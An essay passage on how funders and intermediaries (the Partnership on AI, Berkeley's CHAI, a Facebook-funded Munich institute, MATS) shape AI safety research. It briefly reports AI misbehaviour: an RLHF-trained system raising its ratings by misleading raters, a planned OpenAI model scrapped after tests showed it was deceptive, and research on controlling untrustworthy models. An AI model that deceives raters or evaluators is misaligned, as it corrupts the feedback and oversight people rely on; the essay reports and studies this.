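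Later papers have used the lists. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes many of its research directions as approaches to the 2015 priorities. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* calls *Concrete Problems* (2016) a "landmark paper", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) explains its cleaning robot example. But researchers may cite a list because it gives them a convenient name for work they had already planned. *Concrete Problems* also surveyed 170 earlier papers, so many of its problems had already been studied before it listed them.

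The 2015 meeting clearly raised money, which probably started some projects, and the lists gave researchers a common vocabulary. The evidence that the lists changed which questions the field as a whole studied is much weaker. It is weakest for Singapore, where the organizers openly set out to combine priorities that others had already published.

### Researchers on present harms

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) mentioned privacy and warned that automation could widen inequality by race, class and gender. But the programme in Puerto Rico had no session on discrimination by systems already in use, while it had three hours on a possible "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, objected in *The New York Times* that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to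 affluent white men, who had less to fear from biased software than other people did.

This complaint concerns both the invitations and the definition of an accident. *Concrete Problems* defined an accident as a harmful and unexpected result from a system whose designer intended something else. If a police force uses face recognition to track peaceful protesters, the system does what its buyer wanted, so any harm to the protesters falls outside the definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the original problems with real cases and looked for difficulties that the framework did not adequately address.

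The organizers' replies resemble Berg and Singer's. The 2016 paper named fairness and privacy as important related problems but left them to other researchers. The 2025 Singapore document describes an attempt to include topics from academia, industry and civil society, and acknowledges that technical work alone cannot make AI safe. Its contributors included Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias. These replies are partly persuasive, since any single document has to leave things out. They would be more persuasive if there had been more turnover among the organizers between meetings, because people who repeatedly choose the same scope also repeatedly decide whose expertise counts.

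The 2026 document goes further, setting priorities for preventing sexual images made without consent, protecting children, and stopping chatbots from encouraging vulnerable people to harm themselves. It attributes this emphasis to a rise in incidents over the previous year, so those incidents may have done more than the critics to change the list. None of its seven policy areas is about discrimination.

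## The Partnership on AI

The conferences in Puerto Rico and Asilomar brought companies and academics together for a few days. In September 2016, between the two conferences, Amazon, Facebook, Google (with its subsidiary DeepMind), IBM and Microsoft founded a permanent organization, the Partnership on AI. It is a nonprofit that studies the effects of AI and recommends good practice to the people who build it. According to eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership*, it grew out of about a year of conversations among the five companies' research scientists. Two of its founders, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, had also helped organize the Puerto Rico conference.

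### Equal seats

Fortune (2016) reported that each of the five companies took one seat on a ten-member board. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, Horvitz promised a "fiercely independent" organization, although the companies had pledged to fund it for several years without disclosing the amount. Apple joined in January 2017, and the board grew to six company directors and six others, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, who had just co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

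Universities and civil society groups, such as charities and human rights campaigners, joined as partners. By the end of 2023 there were 119 partners. Partnership on AI's *Meeting the Moment* (2024) classed 19 as industry, 26 as academic and 74 as civil society.

According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors. The board approves the overall research strategy and every new partner, but directors do not decide what an individual project concludes. This resembles the Health Effects Institute's separation of sponsors from science. The large difference is that the Partnership's sponsors, unlike the institute's, sit on its board.

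The equal split also depends on how one classifies OpenAI. The Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) listed it as industry. The report for 2023, a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, listed it as civil society, along with the Mozilla Foundation and UNICEF. Seven of the fourteen directors that year came from Apple, Amazon, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, and the other seven included Brittany Smith of OpenAI. A nonprofit formally controlled OpenAI, but counting it as a company would give companies eight of the fourteen seats.

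### Where the money comes from

The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 7.5 | 0.8 | 6.6 |
| 2018 | 10.2 | 3.0 | 13.9 |
| 2019 | 6.1 | 7.2 | 12.8 |
| 2020 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 12.0 |
| 2021 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 9.6 |
| 2022 | 6.6 | 8.0 | 8.1 |
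| 2023 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| 2024 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 |

The six founding companies made the original multi-year grants. The Partnership saved most of that money, then spent more than it raised in each of the next five years. Foundations such as MacArthur, Ford and Knight also began funding it. In 2025 companies supplied 53 per cent of revenue and philanthropy 47 per cent, according to the Partnership's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

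The filings don't show the same split for earlier years, but fourteen unnamed donors supplied about nine-tenths of the revenue in 2020, and the largest supplied about 14 per cent. Each gave between $300,000 and $1.1 million, according to the Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2023). The Partnership could probably survive losing any one company, but it would struggle if it lost them all.

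The Partnership describes its "primary" corporate funding as general support that companies cannot earmark, which should keep a company from paying for a particular project. The word "primary" allows for exceptions, such as a fellowship on diversity and inclusion in the AI industry that DeepMind paid for. A company could not have directed general support to that subject.

Foundations also have influence over the Partnership. Eric Sears of MacArthur sat on the board from 2017, and Lori McGlinchey of Ford joined in 2024. The MacArthur Foundation's *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* records a grant of $750,000 in 2025 for a little over three years. Each year's share of the grant is less than 3 per cent of the Partnership's 2024 revenue, so MacArthur's influence today comes more from its standing than from its money.

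### Access Now's resignation

The digital rights group Access Now became a partner in 2019. Access Now announced at the time that it hoped to help create and enforce ways of holding companies accountable, and that ethical principles would not be enough without binding rules. It resigned on 13 October 2020. In its letter to the Partnership's leaders, Access Now gave these reasons:

- Civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership.
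- Access Now had not found that the Partnership changed the attitudes of member companies, or got them to consult civil society systematically.
- The members' views differed so much that the Partnership's publications were of little use to a group with firm positions. Access Now wanted human rights assessments and absolute limits on some uses of AI, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. It rejected approaches based on ethics or on managing risk.
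- The pandemic and that year's reckoning over racial justice had made the dangers more urgent. More governments were open to bans, so Access Now could achieve more elsewhere.

The letter also acknowledged that Access Now had learned from its conversations with other partners.

Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She argued that changing industry practice and finding consensus take time, and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She expected more results over the following year and said that companies had already made some "incremental choices" because of their involvement. As examples, she cited a deepfake detection contest in which Facebook and Microsoft took part and the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency. She declined to name the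 companies involved in the fairness work. On facial recognition, she said that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact, and that it was not always best placed to take a position.

Both sides had a point. A year is a short time to judge an organization, and Access Now could not see every decision inside the companies. But outsiders could not check whether any company had changed its behaviour if the Partnership would not name one. Entering a contest was also a small concession, since it did not require Facebook or Microsoft to stop selling anything.

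The dispute over facial recognition was harder to resolve because Amazon and Microsoft both sold the technology and had seats on the board. An organization that works by consensus is unlikely to call for a ban on products its directors' companies sell, even if no director interferes. The Partnership had been bolder about software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which its founding companies were not known for selling. It opposed using such tools in decisions about pretrial detention. Lyons also confirmed that the Partnership had produced no research on how AI concentrates power in large technology companies, though it had begun an initiative on sharing AI's economic benefits. Three topics are too few to establish a pattern, but the Partnership's record on them resembles the tobacco industry's preference for research on hazards other than tobacco.

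Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to the police in June 2020, during the largest protests in American history. The timing suggests that weeks of public pressure led to the suspensions, which discussions within the Partnership had not achieved.

### Unequal leverage

Weak dual accountability helps explain why the resignation changed so little. The nonprofits had equal seats, which gave them votes but not equal leverage. Company partners make an annual contribution, so the Partnership loses money when one leaves. When a campaign group leaves, the Partnership loses the group's reputation and criticism, which matter less when dozens of other nonprofits remain. The Partnership grew to 128 partners by 2024, according to its *Principles to Practice* (2025).

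Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which were partners in 2019, were also no longer listed by 2023. Their reasons are unknown, and other critics of the industry stayed. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had campaigned for bans on facial recognition too, but it remained a partner, and its lawyer Esha Bhandari joined the board in 2024. The ACLU may have judged that it could have more influence from inside, or that staying required little of it.

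The Partnership can recommend that a company test a model before release, but it has no right to examine the model, which limits all its nonprofit members. Its publication rules are better. Directors have no formal say over results, and no company is known to have blocked a report. However, VentureBeat found that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers, so readers could not tell whether a cautious recommendation reflected the evidence or one company's objection.

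### Effects on company practice

The Partnership's main contribution to safety practice is its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The Partnership held a workshop in April 2023, set up a working group in July and published the guidance in October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. More than 50 organizations took part. The guidance recommends precautions that vary with the kind of model and how it is released.

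There is little evidence that companies followed the Partnership's guidance. The Partnership's report for 2023 counted more than ten endorsements and three citations by partners, but a company can endorse guidance that it already follows. One endorser, Joelle Pineau, led AI research at Meta and was vice-chair of the Partnership's board. She praised the guidance's treatment of open models, which Meta was then releasing. Her opinion is informed, but it is not an outside assessment.

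The Partnership obtained better evidence with its framework on synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video made or altered with AI. It required supporters to write case studies of how they applied the framework, and had published 16 by the end of 2024, including ones from OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and the BBC. The organizations wrote about themselves, so they could choose flattering examples. But critics can check a named company's account of a particular decision, and Lyons could not offer them one in 2020.

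The clearest claim of a changed practice concerns data workers, who label examples and rate answers to train a model. The Partnership says OpenAI committed to following the Partnership's guidelines on their working conditions when it developed GPT-4. If OpenAI kept that commitment, Access Now's judgment was right for 2020 but too pessimistic about later years. The change was also a smaller burden on OpenAI than delaying a model would have been.

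The Partnership now also advises governments. In 2016 its founders said they did not intend it to lobby. By 2023 it was holding policy forums and briefing officials, and in 2024 publications from the US standards agency NIST and several other American agencies cited its work. In 2025 it contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and reported on how developers document their models' effects after release. This advice can give regulators access to what companies know, but regulators should take into account that companies pay for just over half of it.

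Most of the largest AI developers are still partners, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic is not on the 2025 list of partners, but it belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are all companies. If developers agree on shared safety practices there, the Partnership's nonprofits will have even less chance to influence those practices.

### Effects on research topics

By the end of 2024 the Partnership had spent about $52 million, far more than the $7 million spent by the grants programme that followed the Puerto Rico conference, but most of it went on the Partnership's own staff, meetings and publications. In 2020 it gave away only about $223,000 of the $8.5 million it spent, so it had little financial influence over what university researchers studied. Safety is only one of its five programme areas, along with fairness, labour, inclusion and the media.

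The Partnership's most direct contribution to technical safety research was SafeLife, a test environment that its staff released in 2019. Research scientist Carroll Wainwright and director of research Peter Eckersley built it on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules. An AI system earns points by creating or removing certain patterns of cells. SafeLife separately measures the system's side effects, meaning how much it disturbs other patterns. Researchers at Oregon State University used SafeLife in 2020 to test a method for limiting side effects.

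SafeLife made side effects easier to study but did not add them to the research agenda, since *Concrete Problems* had listed them three years earlier. It is too abstract for a company to use in judging whether a product is safe to sell. Capture by sponsors is an unlikely explanation for SafeLife, because the topic was already popular with academics and offered the sponsors no obvious advantage.

The AI Incident Database may have done more to broaden the agenda. The Partnership announced it in November 2020, a month after Access Now left, according to the encyclopedia entry *Partnership on AI*. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, led the project, which collects public reports of harm or near-harm from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit an incident without a company granting access to its model. Stanford University's annual *AI Index* uses the database to count incidents. The counts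 depend on what journalists notice, so a rising total may partly reflect more reporting. Still, researchers can use the database to study real failures that developers did not choose to publicize. A separate nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it.

The Partnership also influenced research through the people it employed. Deborah Raji, one of its five research fellows in 2019, said she had been free to pursue her own interests. She later co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, though she might well have written it without the fellowship. Wainwright and Steven Adler, the Partnership's first chief of staff, went on to work on safety at OpenAI, taking what they had learned there to a company the Partnership was trying to influence.

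## University institutes for AI safety

Unlike the Partnership on AI, an institute inside a university pays doctoral students directly and publishes under the university's name, which many readers take as a sign of independence. Researchers have tried to measure whether such institutes in environmental science favour the companies that fund them.

### Energy centers and natural gas

Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, compared 26 university energy centers in the United States, Britain and Canada. Three, at Columbia, MIT and Stanford, had received particularly large donations from oil and gas companies. According to Gizmodo's *How Oil & Gas Funding Distorts Energy Research*, the team gathered 1,706 reports from 2009 to 2020, containing more than a million sentences. To score sentences that mentioned particular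 energy sources, they used VADER, a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms and rates each sentence from −1 to +1.

The three company-funded centers wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable energy. Their scores for gas matched those of the American Gas Association, a trade group that promotes it. The other 23 centers wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas. Reports and tweets from the company-funded centers were also more positive when they named a company that funded the center. Only 23 per cent of the three centers' reports acknowledged their funding.

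Two Columbia professors disputed the study. Jason Bordoff works at the energy center there and so has an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check their main example. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, gave VADER the sentence "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas". It scored 0.735, which is very positive, because VADER rates the mood of the whole sentence and not its attitude to gas. They also found that about a third of the 1,556 passages on gas from Columbia's reports were not proper sentences. Some were tables or page headers. When they asked ChatGPT about each passage's attitude to gas, the results were very different:

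| Rating of Columbia's passages on gas | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 68 per cent | 16 per cent | 16 per cent |
| ChatGPT | 24 per cent | 65 per cent | 11 per cent |

This is good evidence that VADER exaggerated how favorable the Columbia center's reports are to gas. But the study's conclusion depends on differences between centers, and VADER could have exaggerated in the same way for all 26. Bordoff and Heal ran ChatGPT only on Columbia's reports, so they can't show whether the gap between centers would disappear if ChatGPT scored every center's reports.

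Their objection to the comparison group is stronger. Columbia's center writes about wars, pipelines and markets, while many of the other centers concentrate on climate and sustainability, and this difference alone could explain the gap. *Comments on Almond et al* (2025) adds that the centers with less fossil fuel money were more favourable towards oil. This counts against the idea that donors bought goodwill, since most of the donors earn far more from oil than from gas.

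Almond and colleagues did not claim to have shown that funding changed what anyone wrote. Companies may prefer to fund centers that already favor gas. The study also relied on centers' own disclosures, so a center that concealed its donors would have counted among the 23. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* notes that there is little causal evidence linking funding to the direction of research, most of it from the health sciences.

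MIT told Gizmodo that funders cannot approve or reject its reports, and Columbia's center describes the donations it receives as general-use gifts in Bordoff and Heal's *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (2025). Such rules stop donors from editing reports, but staff can still choose subjects with the next donation in mind.

### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, the best-known university center for AI safety, started mainly with philanthropic money. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch it. Stuart Russell, who had helped organize the Puerto Rico conference, led the center with colleagues at Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan.

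The center probably would not have opened without this grant. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, including $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, but most of it was already committed or soon would be. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce a center without substantial new money, and it knew of no other funder likely to provide it soon. Although this is the donor's own account, it indicates what would have happened without the funding much more clearly than the reviews of the 2015 grants could.

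In 2021, Open Philanthropy made a second grant of $11,955,246 over another five years. It also gave $1,126,160 through a separate nonprofit, largely for a computing cluster. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy by June 2022 and about $900,000 from two smaller funders. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied about 95 per cent of the listed money, although the list omits some of Russell's other grants.

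The center spent the money largely on people. According to Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the center was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students in 2020–21 and usually hosted about seven interns a year.

### Machines that have to learn what people want

The center's central idea comes from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues published in June 2016, shortly before the center was founded. The paper described what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The machine has to learn what the person wants while it is helping. In the usual approach, a developer specifies a goal and the machine pursues it, even if the developer left out something important, as King Midas did when he wished for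 everything he touched to turn to gold.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave an example in which a person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, then p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q. The robot knows this formula but not θ. Suppose it starts by treating every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and the true value is 0.52.

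A person who ignores the robot will make two paperclips, since they are worth 1.04 and one of each is worth only 1. The robot infers from this that θ is above 0.5. Its best estimate is 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, so it expects 90 paperclips to be worth 67.5. It makes them, but they are worth only 46.8.

The person could make one of each instead, which is worth 0.04 less on the first move. The robot then concludes that the person values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total rises from 47.84 to 51 because the person used the first move to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as one would alone is not always the best strategy in such a game. Nobody has to program in the teaching or the learning, since the shared reward gives both the person and the robot a reason to do their part.

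The safety argument is that this machine gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on what the person actually wants, and that it has a reason to ask when it is unsure. However, the machine needs an accurate model of how people behave. If that model is wrong, the machine can become confident about the wrong goal.

Assistance games are also very hard to solve, because the machine has to plan for every goal the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a shortcut that made the calculation exponentially easier, but researchers were still working with only a handful of possible goals.

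Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) went much further in *AssistanceZero*, with an assistant that helps to build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup>. The assistant chooses its moves by predicting what the person will do. In one case it built the walls too high, and after the player removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. A simulated player working alone completed about 71 per cent of the house by placing or removing 200 blocks, but with the assistant it completed about 80 per cent in 158 actions. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as a human expert.

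### The method that companies adopted

AI companies took a different route. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, credits Christiano with inventing it at OpenAI. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, describes an early version with three steps that run side by side:

1. An AI system acts, and the developers record what it does.
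2. People look at pairs of short recordings and choose the one they prefer.
3. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to earn high predicted scores.

To train a chatbot with RLHF, people compare answers instead of recordings. Laidlaw and colleagues write that RLHF and its variants became the dominant way to train AI assistants.

Both methods use human input to learn what people want, instead of relying on a goal written by a developer. The companies may not have got this idea from Berkeley's center. Russell had worked on inferring goals from behaviour since 1998, and Christiano's method learns from comparisons instead. The companies left out the most distinctive part of the Berkeley proposal, in which the machine stays uncertain about its goal and treats the user as a partner. An RLHF system is trained to produce answers that people rate highly, so misleading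 a rater can raise its ratings, and it has less incentive to ask what a vague request means.

Practical reasons are enough to explain the companies' choice. RLHF worked with the large models they already had, while assistance games worked only in toy problems for years. But RLHF's success in making products doesn't show that it is the safer method. According to Patel, Christiano himself now thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence.

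Berkeley's independence therefore left its researchers without the companies' models, and their main idea did not get into the companies' products. But independence also let them keep working for nine years on a method with no immediate commercial use, which a company might well have abandoned. Even in 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues could only outline how to apply the method to language models.

The center has been more successful at placing its graduates than at spreading its methods. Its announcements (CHAI 2020, 2021) and Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) name eight doctoral graduates and their next jobs. Four went to universities (Princeton, MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley itself), two to DeepMind, one to the self-driving car company Cruise, and one to FAR.AI, which runs the Alignment Workshops. The list is small and may be selective, but it does not suggest that the center mainly trained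 staff for AI companies.

Rohin Shah, one of the two who joined DeepMind, had started the *Alignment Newsletter* while at Berkeley. He could take the center's ideas with him, but he would have to persuade colleagues who already had a method that worked.

### Institutes that companies pay for

Facebook took a more direct approach to university research in January 2019, when *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019) announced $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. This was $1.5 million a year, compared with $1.1 million a year from the founding grant at Berkeley. Quiñonero Candela, the first person to call the institute independent, was a director of machine learning at Facebook.

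Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019) described a debate over "ethics washing", the practice of companies funding ethics research to look responsible. Williams (2019), in *Will a £6m Facebook grant compromise the independence…*, warned that experts who take money from large technology companies risk being gagged.

The plan for the institute partly addressed these worries. Christoph Lütge, who had held the university's chair in business ethics since 2010, would lead it with an advisory board from academia, civil society and industry, according to PPC Land. Digital Watch's *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich open AI ethics centre* reports that the institute would also look for other public and private donors. Neither safeguard is very strong by itself, because an advisory board can object to a decision but cannot replace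 the funding, and new donors protect an institute only if they give enough to keep it open.

A sponsor that can stop paying has influence even if it asks for nothing in return. In 2021, AI100's *SQ8. What should the roles of academia and industry be*, a chapter by a panel of mostly academic researchers, warned that a company can easily withdraw support from an ethics group whose findings conflict with its interests.

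The same panel noted that academics can study AI's effects on society most easily when companies share data and platforms. ITPro's *Facebook and TUM create joint AI ethics research centre* reports that Facebook would give the Munich centre insight into tools such as Fairness Flow, which looks for unintended bias in algorithms. This could transfer valuable knowledge, but it also lets Facebook decide which of its systems outsiders see.

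Recommendation systems, which choose what people see on social media, are a good test of an institute sponsored by Facebook because the company depends on them. Researchers at the Berkeley center have studied how these systems can change what users want. One of them, Jonathan Stray, co-wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court arguing that platforms' liability should depend on whether they contributed to harm. Academics in Munich could do similar work, but they would risk their sponsor's goodwill.

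Amazon has supported research on trustworthy AI at the University of Pennsylvania, whose PRECISE Center has written of a need "to bridge the divides that often exist between academia and private industry". That aim is reasonable, especially for engineers who want to test methods on real systems. But "trustworthy AI" can include both research that makes Amazon's products more reliable and research that gives customers a reason to avoid them, and only the second kind is good evidence of academic freedom.

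### Philanthropy as a principal

Russell writes in his progress report that the Berkeley center's money comes from "independent donors who share an interest in achieving its objective". These donors may be independent of AI companies, but a donor with a strong interest in the objective is still a principal. Open Philanthropy chose Russell partly because he seemed more focused than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of on the risks that worried it most. It could pick a professor who already agreed with it, so it did not need to change his agenda. The same selection may explain why oil companies fund centers that write favorably about gas.

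Russell chose his own questions, but Open Philanthropy's grant still influenced AI safety research by letting him train dozens of students to work on them, while professors with other views of AI risk had no comparable center. Although Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on global catastrophes, it let the center study other subjects, including the present harms of recommendation systems.

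Five-year grants reduce a donor's day-to-day leverage, and the center also answers to the university, which employs the professors and awards the degrees. Still, a center with one dominant donor has to think about renewal. The 2021 grant was to last only five years, and the center would have to shrink considerably if nobody replaced the funding.

Philanthropic money may also have ties to the industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic once advised Open Philanthropy, whose main donors include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Climate researchers face a similar problem with money from oil fortunes. *A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026) examines how British and American universities handle fossil fuel funding. *A Billion Little Lies*, the campaign group CAAD's account of research by Ceccon and Dordi, quotes a recommendation that funding rules also cover philanthropies whose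 wealth came from fossil fuels. An equivalent rule for AI would require institutes to disclose their donors' shares in AI companies.

Such ties have not kept Russell from criticizing the companies. In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information in *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), he also criticized a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and called for governments to certify models before release, as they certify airliners.

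Russell's outspokenness is limited evidence about the center, because a famous professor with tenure could speak as freely without the center. His students are in a weaker position. Some will want jobs at the companies they study, which gives them a reason to choose topics those companies value, whoever pays for their degrees. They may also need access to unreleased models, which foundation funding can't provide.

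## Research fellowships: MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program

Several fellowships offer young researchers a few months of paid research under a mentor. The mentor often works at an AI company, so fellows can work with company staff without needing a professor to introduce them. One of the largest fellowships is MATS, run by a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London. Its mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from nonprofits such as Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, and from government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. MATS provides fellows with a stipend, housing and computing time.

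MATS began in the winter of 2021–22 with five participants, who met in a part-time reading group for six weeks and then did research for two months. One of them was Ryan Kidd, a physicist who now co-directs MATS and described the pilot on the podcast Into AI Safety. For summer 2026, MATS planned a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

A programme of this size can influence what researchers in a small field study. In 2024 MATS staff estimated that there were about 500 technical AI safety researchers, so a cohort of about 60 fellows equalled roughly an eighth of the field. The staff worried that supporting too many mentors of one kind might accidentally steer the whole field.

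### The chain of trust

MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on what they call a "chain of trust". Staff choose advisers, advisers rate prospective mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose their own projects. MATS explained how this worked for the Winter 2024–25 cohort.

That winter, 87 people applied to be mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to support 80. To rate the applicants, staff listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and recruited the 12 who were available. The advisers came from safety nonprofits, company safety teams, policy think tanks and grant-makers. They scored applicants from 1 to 10, mostly in their own fields, and declared any conflicts of interest. All but one applicant received at least three reviews.

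Staff generally accepted anyone with an average score of 7 or more. They also accepted some applicants with scores between 5 and 7, to broaden the range of research and counter biases they suspected among the advisers. One latecomer was accepted because they were very prominent in the field. Staff therefore had a good deal of discretion, and the agenda did not depend only on the advisers' scores.

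MATS at first kept its advisers anonymous, comparing them to anonymous peer reviewers, who can be honest because nobody can retaliate. One reader objected that the number of advisers who had worked at AI companies gave outsiders almost nothing to check, and suggested letting advisers volunteer their names. MATS later named 10 of the 12, and the other two asked to stay anonymous. The 10 include Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research.

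Publishing the names was an improvement because readers can now look up the advisers and their work. Some advisers also mentor for MATS. Staff ignored any rating that advisers gave themselves, but an adviser could still favour applicants who shared their view of what matters. At the Health Effects Institute, each sponsor could veto candidates for the board that chose the scientific committees. No university or company had a comparable check on MATS's choice of advisers.

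Mentors then choose the fellows. In Winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15 per cent of 429 applicants, but the rate for individual mentors ranged from 2.6 to 33 per cent. Staff now do more of the selection, and for the cohort that starts in January 2027, they screened applicants before any mentor saw them. Mentors then interviewed and ranked the remaining candidates, and a matching process combined their rankings with the candidates' own.

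Mentors differ in how much say they give fellows over the project. In one cybersecurity group in the summer of 2026, the mentors assigned the direction and let the fellows decide how to pursue it. A mentor in mathematical theory planned to settle on a topic with each fellow by the second week.

Another group, the "megastream", combines mentors from several organizations. According to MATS, it starts with a pitch session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere present projects. Fellows have about a week to try some of the projects before they submit their preferences. Whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor and makes the key decisions.

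Fellows can pitch their own ideas and have a real choice among dozens of projects. But most of these projects address questions that established researchers already want answered, and a company hosts the session. The session also lacks mediated revealing, since everyone present learns which organization wants what.

### Which research areas got mentors

The table shows how each research area fared in Winter 2024–25. "Oversight and control" covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the damage if one misbehaves. "Agency" is mostly theory about how agents pursue goals and cooperate. The applicant figures add up to 86, one less than the total.

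| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61 per cent | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57 per cent | 17 | 2.1 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40 per cent | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40 per cent | 10 | 1.7 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29 per cent | 18 | 2.6 |
| All | 86 | 38 | 44 per cent | 77 | 2.0 |

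Interpretability researchers were the largest group of mentor applicants and had the lowest acceptance rate. Seven became mentors, whereas about eleven would have at the average rate. Those accepted received more fellows each than mentors in any other area, which partly offset their smaller number.

The make-up of the advisory group does not obviously explain the gap, since six of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability and six on control, with some overlap. The interpretability applicants may have been less experienced, or the advisers may have thought the area already had enough people. Staff used the range of scores between 5 and 7 to add variety, so they may also have passed over interpretability researchers in that range. Only the ratings could settle this, and MATS keeps them confidential.

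Governance accounted for 17 per cent of applicants and 16 per cent of mentors, but only 10 per cent of fellows. This matters because governance researchers are the most likely to ask whether a company should delay a release, or how competition affects its safety decisions. A shortage of mentors had limited the area earlier. Kidd wrote in 2024 that seven of the 25 governance and policy researchers MATS had approached for that year's programmes had shown interest. He thought specialist governance fellowships were already using much of the available talent.

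### A smaller share for interpretability

The low acceptance rate for interpretability followed a change in priorities that MATS had announced in advance. In Winter 2023–24, 44 per cent of fellows worked on interpretability, and 52 per cent of the final presentations involved it. Staff concluded that mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out step by step how a model computes its answers, was over-represented. MATS said it would shift towards evaluations, oversight and control, and would set up an advisory board to help select mentors.

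MATS planned for 35 per cent of its summer 2024 fellows to work on interpretability, but by winter 2024–25 the share was down to 23 per cent. The number of interpretability fellows fell from about 28 to 18, even though the cohort grew from 63 to 77. Over the same year, the share in oversight and control rose from 17 to 31 per cent, and the share in evaluations from 18 to 22 per cent.

This is unusually good evidence that an intermediary can change what young researchers work on. MATS stated its aim beforehand, and the numbers then changed as planned. The change also went against applicants' preferences, since interpretability was the most popular area among the 1,331 people who applied for a fellowship in the two 2024 programmes.

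MATS's effect on the whole field is much less certain, because mentors it turned away could still recruit students elsewhere, and rejected applicants could study interpretability without it.

The change does not look like capture by companies either. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both have large interpretability teams, so a programme serving their hiring needs would have had little reason to cut that area. But they also employ people to work on oversight and control, so the change did not clearly go against their interests.

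### What the funders wanted

The influence of MATS's funders is easier to document. In a forum discussion about the Summer 2023 cohort, Kidd wrote that the choice of mentors was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". He added that MATS largely agreed with those preferences but wanted more varied funding so it could support more speculative research. In 2024, MATS acknowledged that the number of fellows it could afford depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors.

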